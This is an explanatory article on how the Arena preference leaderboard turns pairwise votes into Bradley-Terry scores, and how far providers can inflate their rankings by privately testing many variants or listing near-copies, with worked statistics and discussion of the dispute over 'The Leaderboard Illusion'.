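# Strategic manipulation and style bias in pairwise preference leaderboards for AI models

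## How does a preference leaderboard turn votes into a ranking?

A pairwise preference leaderboard ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they like better. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes. A statistical model then turns the votes into one score for each AI model, and the leaderboard lists the models by score. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena (arena.ai), which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Its original board covers everyday text chat, and it now has separate boards for images, video, web programming and more. As of 22 November 2026, the text board had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026).

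In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the platform's design, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) pointed out that fixed test questions can leak into training data, and that for many complex tasks nobody can write down the correct answer. Having real users ask new questions and judge the answers avoids both problems, but it also makes the ranking depend on who votes and what they like.

### One battle

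Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Arena supplies no prompts, so a visitor writes her own, such as a request for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Two answers appear side by side, and she does not know which two models Arena picked. She can vote for either answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep writing to both models until she has a favourite. Conversations in the data of Chiang and colleagues averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes rest on a single exchange.

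The models' names appear after the user votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and Arena draws a new pair after every vote, even if the user stays in the same chat. Votes from the mode in which users choose two models by name do not count. An answer can reveal which model wrote it, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mention a model or its maker. Some of the names are codenames for models not yet released.

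Since 12 May 2026, some votes have come from chats that began with a single model. Arena turns a tenth of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists two biases in these votes: people favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both biases along with the scores and corrects for them.

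*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced the platform in May 2023 with nine open models and about 4,700 votes from its first week. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Chiang and colleagues reported a total of 1.5 million votes in conference slides later that year. All nine original names were still on the leaderboard in November 2026. Vicuna 13B, which led in the first week, ranked 393rd, and the other eight ranked between 415th and last.

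LMArena began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. It announced $150 million of new investment in January 2026 and has since changed its name. Providers, the companies and laboratories that submit models, cite its rankings when they present their work and use it to try out models before release. Buyers can see the cost of a typical task next to each score, and LMArena's *New Product* offered businesses evaluations of their own. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the scores had become a yardstick for billions of dollars of investment.

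### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking would list models by the share of battles they win. But a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often than one that mostly meets strong ones, so the raw share is unfair unless everybody plays everybody equally often. Arena deals with this through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number, its strength. Only the difference between two strengths affects the chance that one competitor beats the other. If $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the strengths of models A and B, then

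$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B)}}.$$

These strengths come out as small, awkward numbers. Arena multiplies them by $400/\ln 10$, about 174, and adds a constant, and the result is the Arena score. With $d$ for A's lead over B in points, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. Leads at the top of the board are far smaller. With a 2-point lead, the chance of winning is $1/(1 + 10^{-2/400}) = 1/1.9886$, or 50.3%, which is about 503 wins in a thousand battles. A 30-point lead gives about 54%. Solving the formula for the lead gives $d = 400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a model that beats another 58% of the time is about 56 points ahead of it.

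The constant is arbitrary, because adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any predicted win rate. A score of 1500 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score on the same leaderboard.

Arena estimates the models' strengths with logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, sets out the calculation. The data form a table with a row for each battle and a column for each model. Each row has +1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is recorded as 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. It does this by minimizing the total penalty over all battles, where the penalty for each battle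 is the negative logarithm of the probability that the strengths gave to the actual result. For example, if a model has a 90% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.1 if it wins and 2.3 if it loses. In the plain version of the method, the best strengths make every model's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

When Arena adopted the method, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Some pairs of models meet much more often than others, so Arena gives extra weight to battles between the rarer pairs. The regression can also include other variables, such as the length and formatting of the answers.

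The fit can predict how two models compare even if no one has voted on that pair. Suppose A beats B in 60 battles out of 100, B beats C in 60 out of 100, and A and C have never been paired. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so A is rated about 70 points above B and 141 above C, and the model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. With 427 models there are about 91,000 possible pairs, and these predictions let Arena rank all the models without collecting a good sample of votes on each pair.

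Many people still call Arena's numbers Elo scores, and for the first seven months they were. Elo is the rating system of chess. It uses the same curve to turn a lead into a win probability, but it works through the games one at a time. After each game a player's rating $R$ becomes

$$R + K(S-E),$$

where $E$ is the result the ratings predicted, $S$ is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating. The code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces from Arena's notebook has $K$ at 4, so a win over an equal opponent earns 2 points.

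Giving recent games more weight suits chess players, who improve and decline, but it suits a fixed AI model poorly. With $K$ at 4 and evenly matched opponents, the weight of a vote halves after about 120 further battles, and the rating keeps fluctuating around its true value with a standard deviation of about 19 points, no matter how many votes come in. Both figures follow from the update rule if the opponents' ratings stay fixed. The order of the votes also affects the ratings. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the platform, reported considerable variability in the ratings and described a workaround in which the votes are shuffled into 1,000 different orders and the ratings computed for each.

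In December 2023 the group switched to Bradley-Terry, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. It could do this because, unlike a chess federation, it had a record of every game, and because most models do not change from week to week. The switch barely changed the average ratings or the order of the models, but it narrowed the confidence intervals, which had been too wide. Readers could then see which models had too few votes for a firm score.

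### What the scores take for granted

The method assumes that a single strength can describe each model, regardless of the prompt or opponent. In the example of A, B and C, this assumption would fail if A and C now met 100 times and A won only 55 of those battles instead of the predicted 69, perhaps because C is good at the things A is bad at. No set of three strengths could then reproduce all three results. The best compromise would put A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C, which implies that A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time. In the actual votes, A beat B 60% of the time and C 55% of the time. A's lead over B would halve, even though neither model nor the results between them had changed.

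Real models have uneven strengths. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's weekly digest of Arena's boards, listed Moonshot's Kimi K3 12th overall and 6th on coding prompts in early September 2026. An overall score averages over such differences in a way that depends on the mix of prompts and opponents.

Chiang and colleagues knew that the Bradley-Terry formula might not fit the votes, so they computed margins of error with the "sandwich" method, which still works in large samples when the formula is wrong. This safeguard is limited because the margin then measures only how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting score. A narrow margin is not evidence that a single score describes an AI model well.

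Old and new votes also measure different things if a provider changes a model without renaming it, or if the population of voters changes. Arena ran into this problem early with OpenAI's GPT-4, after pooling the votes for its March and June 2023 versions. When Arena separated them for the switch to Bradley-Terry, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap equivalent to a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS suggested that users might really prefer the March version, that the voters and their prompts might have changed over the summer, or that the comparison might be unfair because Arena had withdrawn the March version in June and it had never faced the newer competing models. LMSYS then put the March version back into battles, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes, which is some evidence against the last two explanations.

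The mix of votes has also changed more recently. In May 2026, the text score began to include votes from battles that Arena draws from one-model chats. Arena reported that these battles lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding, so from that month the score measured something slightly different.

A score predicts how a model would do with the people who vote on Arena and the prompts they bring. In Chiang and colleagues' data, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The scores therefore give a company little evidence about which model would work best for customer service in Spanish.

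Finally, the comparisons have to form a connected network. If the models were split into two halves that never faced each other, adding 200 points to every model in one half would not change any prediction about a battle that took place, so the two halves would have no common scale. Arena is far from this extreme, but the gap between two models can still be very uncertain if they share only a few opponents, even when both have plenty of votes.

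Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that picks a pair of models more often when another vote on that pair would shrink the margin of error more. This steers votes towards close contests rather than lopsided ones.

### How much of a score is luck

Even if every assumption held, votes would be noisy, and the size of the noise is easy to work out roughly. Take a model that has fought $n$ battles against opponents of its own strength, whose scores Arena already knows well. Each battle is close to a coin toss, and the share of heads in $n$ tosses has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Near an even contest, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Arena points; more exactly, the slope of the conversion formula at $p = 1/2$ is $4 \times 400/\ln 10$, or 695 points for a whole unit of $p$. Multiplying the two gives

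$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}.$$

At 3,000 votes this comes to 6.3 points. To halve it takes four times as many votes.

Readers can check the rough formula against the margins that Arena publishes. These are 95% intervals, as the sample output in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's post introducing its public ranking code, confirms. The sample gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a variance of 10.85, which means a standard error of 3.3, and an interval of 6.5 points either way, which is 1.96 standard errors. The table below compares 1.96 times the rough formula with margins that IT之家 took from the leaderboards of early September and late November 2026.

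| Model | Board | Votes | Published margin | Rough formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | September | 2,906 | ±11 | ±13 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | September | 3,240 | ±10 | ±12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | November | 4,255 | ±10 | ±10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | November | 5,611 | ±8 | ±9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | November | 28,856 | ±5 | ±4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | November | 84,109 | ±3 | ±2 |

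The formula matches the published margins fairly well for one that fits on a single line, but its errors follow a pattern. With few votes, the published margins are a little narrower than the formula's, probably because a tie counted as half a win adds less noise than a coin toss. With many votes, they are wider, likely because the opponents' scores and the corrections for style and position are also uncertain, and more votes on a model only partly reduce that uncertainty.

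None of these margins covers the assumptions. They describe the luck of the draw among voters and prompts like the ones Arena already has.

### A crowded top

In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text board with 1507 points, Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was second with 1505, and the tenth model had 1492. By the formula above, the leader would beat the runner-up in 50.3% of battles and the tenth model in 52%. Distinguishing a true 2-point gap from zero at the usual 95% confidence level would take roughly 230,000 votes for each model, but the leader had 27,189 and the runner-up 72,099.

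The scores had spread out slightly by the week of 23 to 29 November, the latest for which IT之家 printed the table. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (High) was first with 1527 ± 10, and its Gemini 4 Argon (High) was second with 1520 ± 5. The margin on the 7-point gap between them is about ±11, so the lead could be due to chance. The tenth-place model scored 1501, 26 points behind the leader, so the leader would be expected to beat it just under 54% of the time. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of each other.

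A buyer can use the same table to weigh a model's score against its cost. Arena listed Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) in 11th place with 1498 points and a typical cost of one cent per task, compared with five cents for the leader. Based on these scores, a buyer comparing answers from the two models would prefer the cheaper model's answer in about 46 cases out of 100.

Arena warns readers about the crowding by printing a "rank spread" next to each model's plain rank, which gives the best and worst places possible within the margins. Arena defines the best place as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's. On the late November figures, Gemini 4 Carbon could be anywhere from first to fourth. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), in eighth place with a margin of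 ±8, could be as high as third or as low as 15th, and possibly lower. Press reports and launch announcements tend to quote the plain rank.

Scores are even closer lower on the leaderboard. In that same week, only 6 points separated 22nd place (1488) from 30th (1482), so a small change in score can move a model several places. IT之家 listed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) 24th with 1485 points in mid-November and 29th with 1482 a week later. Three new models had entered above it, which explains much of the fall, and the 3-point drop explains the rest. The following week it gained one point and rose two places. Its margin was about ±8 throughout, so there is no reason to think that voters' opinion of it had changed.

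A small gain in score can move a model up several places on a board like this. In late November, an extra 6.3 points, one standard error at 3,000 votes, would have brought the tenth model level with the fifth and the 30th level with the 22nd.

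## How much can a provider gain by testing many private variants and publishing the best?

A provider can test several unreleased versions of a model, called private variants, on Arena and release only the one that scores best. Arena publishes scores only for models that the public can use, so readers don't see the rejected variants' scores and cannot tell whether a new model's score was the only one its provider obtained or the best of thirty.

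Singh, Nan and colleagues examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, released in April 2025 and later presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The lead authors worked at Cohere, whose Command and Aya models compete on Arena. Cohere stood to benefit from a finding that the leaderboard favoured its larger rivals, but its place on the board also let the team run live experiments. Arena had its own reputation to protect. Its reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, rejects most of the paper's claims but accepts some of its recommendations.

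### Counting the private variants

Arena appears to remove private battles from the data it releases, so the team gathered its own. From January to March 2025, a script opened Arena in a browser and collected 5,864 battles. It asked the models who they were, and most named their maker. A variant codenamed "kronus", for example, identified itself as Llama, Meta's model family, 73 times. The question also kept the script from affecting the ranking, because Arena filters out such chats. As a further precaution, the script then asked a question that both models would get right, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. In March the team collected about 500 more battles on Arena's vision board, where prompts can include images.

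On the text board, the team found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Cohere had four, all part of the team's own experiments, and the startup Reka had one. Meta had another 16 on the vision board, for a total of 43. The team found none from academic laboratories. Meta tested its 27 text variants before it released Llama 4, and the one model it then made public took second place on the leaderboard.

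These counts rely on the models' answers about their identity, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass each prompt to another model, answered that they were ChatGPT, and the team had to reassign them. A few of the Meta labels are based on only one or two answers. Different codenames may also refer to identical models, since seven of Meta's 27 were called "unicorn-engine" plus a number. The counts could also be too low, because a sample of a few thousand battles could easily miss variants and the team could not trace 14 other codenames to any provider. In its reply, Arena lists six claims it considers wrong, and the count of 27 is not among them.

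The paper also offers circumstantial evidence that the practice is older. A Google Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took it back the next day. Singh and colleagues argued that a company is unlikely to top the board twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many variants there were.

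The two sides disagree about who knew that providers could test many variants privately. Singh and colleagues believed that Arena had told only certain providers. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

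Both accounts can be largely true. Arena also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version was unclear about this. A small laboratory could have learned from the policy that it was allowed to test an unreleased model without realising that its rivals were testing dozens. The audit does not show that Arena turned anyone away. Even with equal access, though, a laboratory that can afford to train only two candidates has fewer to choose from than one that can train 27.

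### Separating luck from real differences

The highest-scoring of several private variants may have been lucky in its votes, or it may really be better at winning them. A short calculation gives the size of each effect.

Suppose a provider has $N$ variants of a model. Each has a true score, the one it would settle at if Arena could collect unlimited votes. The true scores scatter around the family's average with a standard deviation of $t$ points. Testing measures each true score with a random error whose standard deviation is $s$ points. If both kinds of variation follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and are independent, the measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$, and the expected lead of the top-scoring variant over the family average is

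$$m(N)\sqrt{s^2+t^2},$$

where $m(N)$ is the expected value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Because it grows so slowly, the first few variants bring most of the benefit.

The lead divides between luck and real strength in proportion to their variances:

$$\text{luck} = m(N)\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}, \qquad \text{real advantage} = m(N)\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}.$$

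If a provider tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, $s$ is about 6.3 points. If $t$ is 15, the measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{39.7+225}$, or 16.3 points, and the winner's expected lead over the family's average is twice that, about 33 points. Luck accounts for 39.7/264.7 of the lead, or 15%, which is 5 points. The other 28 points are a real advantage at winning votes. If the family's average is 1470, the provider can expect to publish a score of about 1503 for a variant whose true score is about 1498.

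If the 27 variants are identical, $t$ is zero. The winner still leads by about 13 points, and all of that is luck.

| Variants tested | $m(N)$ | Lead if the variants are identical (all luck) | Lead if $t$ = 15 | Part of that lead due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 | 19 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 33 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 37 | 5 |

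Luck contributes less to the winner's lead when the variants differ more in quality, because those differences then have more influence on which variant comes first. Luck contributes more when each variant gets fewer votes. With 1,000 votes per variant instead of 3,000, $s$ rises to 11 points. If $t$ is unchanged, the winner of 27 variants then leads by about 37 points, of which 13 are due to luck.

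These are large amounts on a leaderboard where 26 points separated first place from tenth in late November 2026.

The value of 15 for $t$ is an assumption. It means two variants picked at random would differ by about 17 points on average, so the better one would win 52% of their battles. That seems modest for models with different final training, but nobody outside the providers knows the typical figure.

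The calculation also compares the winner with an average variant, but a provider that couldn't test privately on Arena would use its own tests to choose a variant. If those tests had a correlation of 0.5 with the true Arena scores, using them to choose the best of the 27 variants would gain about 15 points. Testing on Arena would then add about 13 real points and 5 from luck. That added gain is probably a fairer measure of what private testing is worth, though the correlation is another guess.

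A provider could gain more by testing in rounds, such as testing nine variants, building nine new ones from the winner, and repeating this once more. If each batch had a spread of 15 points around the previous winner's true score, three rounds would raise the true score by about 62 points, compared with 28 from testing 27 variants at once. In practice, the gains would probably shrink each round as the easy improvements ran out.

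### Where the 100-point claim comes from

The most widely disputed number in the paper is a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. Singh and colleagues got it from a simulation. They drew each variant's true score from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, picked the highest, and averaged that maximum over 100 runs. They repeated this for every number of variants from one to 50.

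Arena correctly objected that the variance was arbitrary and that the size of the gain depended entirely on it. Since $m(10)$ is 1.54, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Two variants picked at random would then differ by 73 points on average, and the better one would win 60% of their battles. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the final candidates for a release usually perform similarly.

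The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain. An appendix describes the same plot as showing a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which would require a standard deviation of about 27. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical analysis linked from Arena's reply, attributes to the paper a gain of 100 points from 20 variants, which would require about 54. No single normal distribution fits all three figures. The team's NeurIPS slides mention a different simulation comparing two providers and give no figure in points. The 100-point gain is a simulation result, so it can't be cited as a measurement of anything that happened on Arena.

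The simulation with two providers supports a sounder conclusion. Provider A has the weaker family of models on average but tests many variants and publishes the best. Provider B submits one model, and A's winner finishes above it. This can happen with a much smaller spread than 65 points. In the example with 27 variants, suppose that A's average variant is 20 points weaker than B's single entry. On average, A's winner would score 13 points higher than B's model, and its true score would be 8 points higher.

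In this case, Arena's voters would prefer A's published model, and a user choosing between the two published models would not be misled about that. But it would be a mistake to conclude that A builds stronger models, because B might have had an even better variant that it never tested.

*Feedback on Figure 7* describes a simulation in which Arena used its own real data to model submitting the same model many times. Arena reported that the highest score was about 11 points above the model's true score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

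The 11 points are close to the 14 that the calculation above gives for 50 identical variants. The difference probably arises because real votes are a little less noisy than coin tosses. Arena's published margin for a model with 3,240 votes implies a standard error of about 5.1 points, and with that value the calculation gives 11.5. Singh and colleagues also worked out the case of identical variants in their appendix. They replaced $m(N)$ with $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is simpler but always somewhat too high, and found 17.7 points for 50 variants.

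The two sides therefore nearly agree about luck. Their headline numbers, 11 and 100, differ mainly because Arena's simulation set the true spread $t$ to zero, while the paper's implies a spread of about 65 points. *Feedback on Figure 7* also criticizes the paper's simulation for drawing from normal distributions instead of fitting the Bradley-Terry model. This matters much less, because scores fitted to thousands of votes are close to normally distributed.

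The dispute is also partly about the meaning of "selection bias". The paper's appendix uses the term for the winner's whole lead, including the part that comes from real differences between variants, and concludes that the bias never disappears, however many votes Arena collects. Arena uses the term only for the part that comes from luck, which does disappear as votes accumulate. *Feedback on Figure 7* accuses the paper of conflating the two, and the charge is fair for the appendix's formula, because an error in a score is different from an accurate score for a carefully chosen model. But Arena simulated only identical variants, which left out what is probably the larger part of a provider's gain.

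Arena's argument that luck adds only a tiny amount to a score assumes at least 3,000 votes per model. But Arena also said in its reply that, until then, it had announced models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. At 2,000 votes, the expected gain from picking the best of 50 identical variants is about 17 points instead of 14.

### Two live tests

The team also tested the effect on Arena itself, using Cohere's own models. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that handles images and text, without telling Arena they were the same. It submitted only two copies to limit its use of voters' time. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them.

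Arena replied that the paper omitted the confidence intervals. It gave the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054, the second with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. The intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise.

Arena is right about the noise. Margins of that size imply standard errors of about 14 and 10 points for the two scores, and about 17 for the difference between them. Two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about one time in three. But this does not refute the experiment, because Singh and colleagues knew the copies were identical and were arguing that a provider could publish the luckier score. With these margins, publishing the higher-scoring of two identical copies would gain about 7 points on average over submitting one.

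The margins also suggest that the two copies had few votes, about 600 and 1,200 by the rough formula $347/\sqrt{n}$. The gain from luck in this test is therefore larger than a provider could expect from two copies with 3,000 votes each, which would be about 4 points on average.

In the second test, the team entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had looked like strong candidates for release on Cohere's internal measures, and each did slightly better on a different set of benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them. If their margins of error were similar to those of the copies of the smaller model, luck alone would produce a 38-point gap only about one time in 40, so some of the difference is probably real.

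Subtracting the noise variance from the squared gap between this pair gives a rough estimate of the true spread, with $t$ at about 24 points. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner would then lead by about 50 points, of which only 3 would be due to luck. But one pair is very weak evidence about a spread, and a true value close to zero or as high as 65 could also have produced this gap. The authors also describe the two scores as the highest and lowest they obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

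Even so, this experiment is more informative about real testing than the one with identical copies, because providers have little reason to enter the same model twice in private. They learn much more from comparing different models.

### What fresh votes change

Arena's main defence is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. A variant that won partly through luck has no reason to be lucky again, so votes cast after the provider has made its choice, called fresh votes, are free of selection bias. If Arena fits the score to all the votes together, the luck fades gradually. With $n_0$ votes from before the choice, $n_1$ fresh votes and an initial luck of $b$ points, the amount left is roughly

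$$b\,\frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}.$$

In the example with 27 variants, luck adds 5 points to the winner's initial score, which is based on 3,000 votes. Another 3,000 votes reduce that gain to about 2.5 points, and 27,000 new votes reduce it to half a point. Popular models on the text board receive that many, so luck from private testing should be negligible in their long-run scores, and Arena is right that the bias disappears for them.

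Fresh votes take time to correct for this luck, and scores get the most attention when a model is new. Under the practice Arena described in its reply, a model could collect the required 2,000 votes entirely during private testing and then appear on the leaderboard with no fresh votes. When its provider announced it, its score would still include all the luck from picking the best variant.

As a partial remedy, Arena proposed that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. If the model already had 2,000 votes from testing, the fresh votes would halve the points it had gained by luck before the label came off, from about 16 to 8 with 27 identical variants. A provider that tested exactly ten variants would avoid the label, although the top scorer among ten identical variants with 2,000 votes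 each would still gain about 12 points by luck. As worded, the proposal also would not cover a provider that tested 30 variants in three batches of ten.

Arena could remove the luck completely by excluding the earlier votes from a published model's score. The score would be noisier at first, with a standard error of about 8 points after 2,000 new votes, but it would not be biased in the provider's favour.

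Statisticians call this kind of luck the winner's curse, and it also occurs without private testing. If ten equally strong public models each had a standard error of 4 points, the leader's score would be about 6 points too high on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies a statistical correction for this effect on AI leaderboards. The correction reduces the inflation in the winning score, but nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

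None of these remedies reduces the 28 points of real advantage in the example, and Arena does not want them to. It argued that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help people find the best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, Arena said it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

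This argument works if Arena voters' preferences are a good guide to what other users need. If two variants are equally accurate but one gives clearer explanations, votes can reveal the difference, and a provider that releases the clearer variant helps its users. A fixed set of test questions might miss that difference.

But selection favors anything that wins votes. Suppose that half of the variance in the variants' true scores comes from the quality of their answers, and the other half from how well they suit a taste that Arena's voters have and other users do not, such as a liking for cheerful openings. If the two are independent, 14 of the winner's 28 real points come from quality and 14 from suiting that taste. Fresh votes would still show all 28 points, because they come from the same kind of voters.

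Choosing a variant by its Arena score can also mean releasing a model that is worse at other tasks. Singh and colleagues described how a laboratory typically finishes development with several variants that excel at different tasks and has to compromise between many tests when it picks one. A clear lead on Arena can influence that choice. The provider may then release the variant with the most cheerful openings instead of one that was better at, say, long legal documents, which would raise its Arena score but give some customers a worse model.

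Arena has the data to measure the luck directly. For every model that went through private testing, it could publish one score from the votes cast before the provider's choice and another from the votes cast afterwards. If the first were about 5 points higher on average, the gap would match the example with 27 variants. A smaller gap would mean either fewer variants or larger real differences between them. Researchers would have to test the released and rejected variants outside Arena to find out how much of the remaining advantage is useful to people who do not vote there, and only the providers have the rejected variants.

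## Can a provider gain by entering near-copies of a model?

A provider can openly get several chances at a good score by releasing nearly identical models under different names, waiting for Arena to list them, and advertising the one that ranks highest. A near-copy entered as a separate competitor is called a clone. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the platform's policy as of 30 April 2026, sets no limit on how many similar public models one provider may list. The policy does prevent providers from hiding a bad result, because Arena will not stop testing a public model once testing has begun.

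Closely related entries already appear on the same leaderboard. On 27 July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to the text board twice, at its "high" and "max" settings. The two entries are not identical, and buyers have good reason to compare them, but the rating method treats them as unrelated, as it would two identical models.

Hays and colleagues (ICML 2026) found in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that clones often help a provider rank highly, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Random variation in the votes is enough to create this advantage when every vote is honest, every model has a single true strength, and every score is public.

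### An extra draw and a new competitor

In the paper's model, every pair of AI models is compared equally often, and providers care about coming first, either on the whole leaderboard or on a part of it, such as open-weight models or models below a certain price. Each provider places its own value on coming first in each of these lists.

A clone gives its provider another chance at a high score through random error, just as a second identical private variant would. With 3,000 votes each, the higher-scoring copy will be on average about 3.6 points above the true score they share.

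The clone also competes with every other model on the board, including the original. It may take first place from the original, but the provider loses nothing if it does. Its battles add results to the regression, which shifts the other models' scores slightly. Hays and colleagues proved that this shift becomes small on a board with many models and many votes per pair, because the clone is only one opponent among hundreds.

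The paper assumes that adding a clone also adds new battles. On Arena, the clone would share a limited supply of votes with the other models. But with 427 models on the board, one more entry would reduce the other models' votes by only about 0.2% each, which would hardly widen their margins of error.

The extra draw is worth most to a model with a real but uncertain chance of winning. A copy of a hopeless model is also hopeless, and a model that is certain to win needs no help. The theorem makes this precise with two small positive numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A model counts as competitive if there are lists, worth at least $\varepsilon$ in total to its provider, on each of which

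- the model has a chance of at least $\delta$ of finishing first, and
- other providers have a chance of at least $\delta$ of taking first place instead.

Adding one more copy of a competitive model raises the provider's expected payoff if the board has enough models and each pair has enough votes. Both thresholds depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A model with weaker chances gains less from a second copy, so the board must be larger for that gain to exceed the disturbance from the new competitor.

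### Ten equal providers

Suppose $n$ providers each have one model, all of exactly the same strength. Luck alone decides the order, so each has a chance of $1/n$ of coming first. If one provider enters $k$ copies, there are $k+n-1$ equally strong models on the board and it owns $k$ of them. Its chance of coming first is therefore

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}.$$

With ten providers, the chances are as follows.

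| Copies entered by one provider | Its chance of first place | Chance of each of the nine rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 9% |
| 5 | 36% | 7% |
| 10 | 53% | 5% |
| 91 | 91% | 1% |

Collecting more votes would not change any of these numbers. The gaps between the scores would shrink, but one of the equal models would still come first. Fresh votes remove the luck from a private variant's score, but they don't help with public copies, because the provider never commits to one copy and can point to whichever is ahead after each update.

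If all ten providers entered ten copies each, every provider would be back at 10%, so none would have gained. The ranking would also be noisier, because spreading the votes over 100 models instead of 10 would make the standard error of each score about three times as large.

The example also reveals an error in the theorem's proof. If $P$ is the provider's chance with its existing entries and $p$ is the chance that the new copy beats every rival, the proof gives a combined chance of at least $P+p-Pp$, apart from the small disturbance. For two copies among ten equal providers, that would be at least 19%, but the true figure is 18.2%. Both copies face the same rivals, so a rival's lucky run lowers both copies' chances, and the proof ignores this dependence when it averages over the rivals' results. The theorem's conclusion probably still holds, since it only requires the new copy to beat every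 rival reasonably often when the original fails to.

### How many places a clone is worth on Arena

Real models are rarely exactly equal, and enough votes will reveal a true difference. How much a clone helps a provider in practice therefore depends on how close together the board's scores are relative to their margins of error. To estimate this benefit, Hays and colleagues ran simulations on a snapshot of Arena's largest boards from 1 January 2026.

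The researchers treated the published scores as the models' true strengths. They added one to five clones of each model in turn, simulated votes using the Bradley-Terry formula, and refitted the scores. Each pair of models received that board's average number of votes per pair. They then compared the best rank among the copies with the model's rank without clones.

Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. Each additional clone brought a slightly smaller gain. The largest gains were on the coding, expert and multi-turn boards, which averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair. A single clone raised some models on these boards by about eight places on average. Gains were much smaller on the main text board because it had more votes per pair.

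Most of the benefit went to models in crowded parts of a board. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing, partly because scores are more spread out at the extremes and partly because a model that ranks second can rise only one place. The simulation is therefore less worrying for the contest for first place than a gain of eight places suggests. A provider that moves from 60th to 52nd on the coding board benefits only if buyers look that far down, for example to find the best model at a certain price.

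On the text board in late November 2026, 6 points separated 22nd place from 30th, or about three quarters of a point per place. In that range, entering a second copy would gain a provider 3.6 points, or roughly five places, if each copy had 3,000 votes. With 30,000 votes per copy, the gain would be about 1.1 points, or one to two places.

The simulation probably understates how much a clone can help a new model. The text board has 9.2 million votes, an average of about 43,000 per model, and a newly listed model has far fewer.

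### You-Rank-We-Rank

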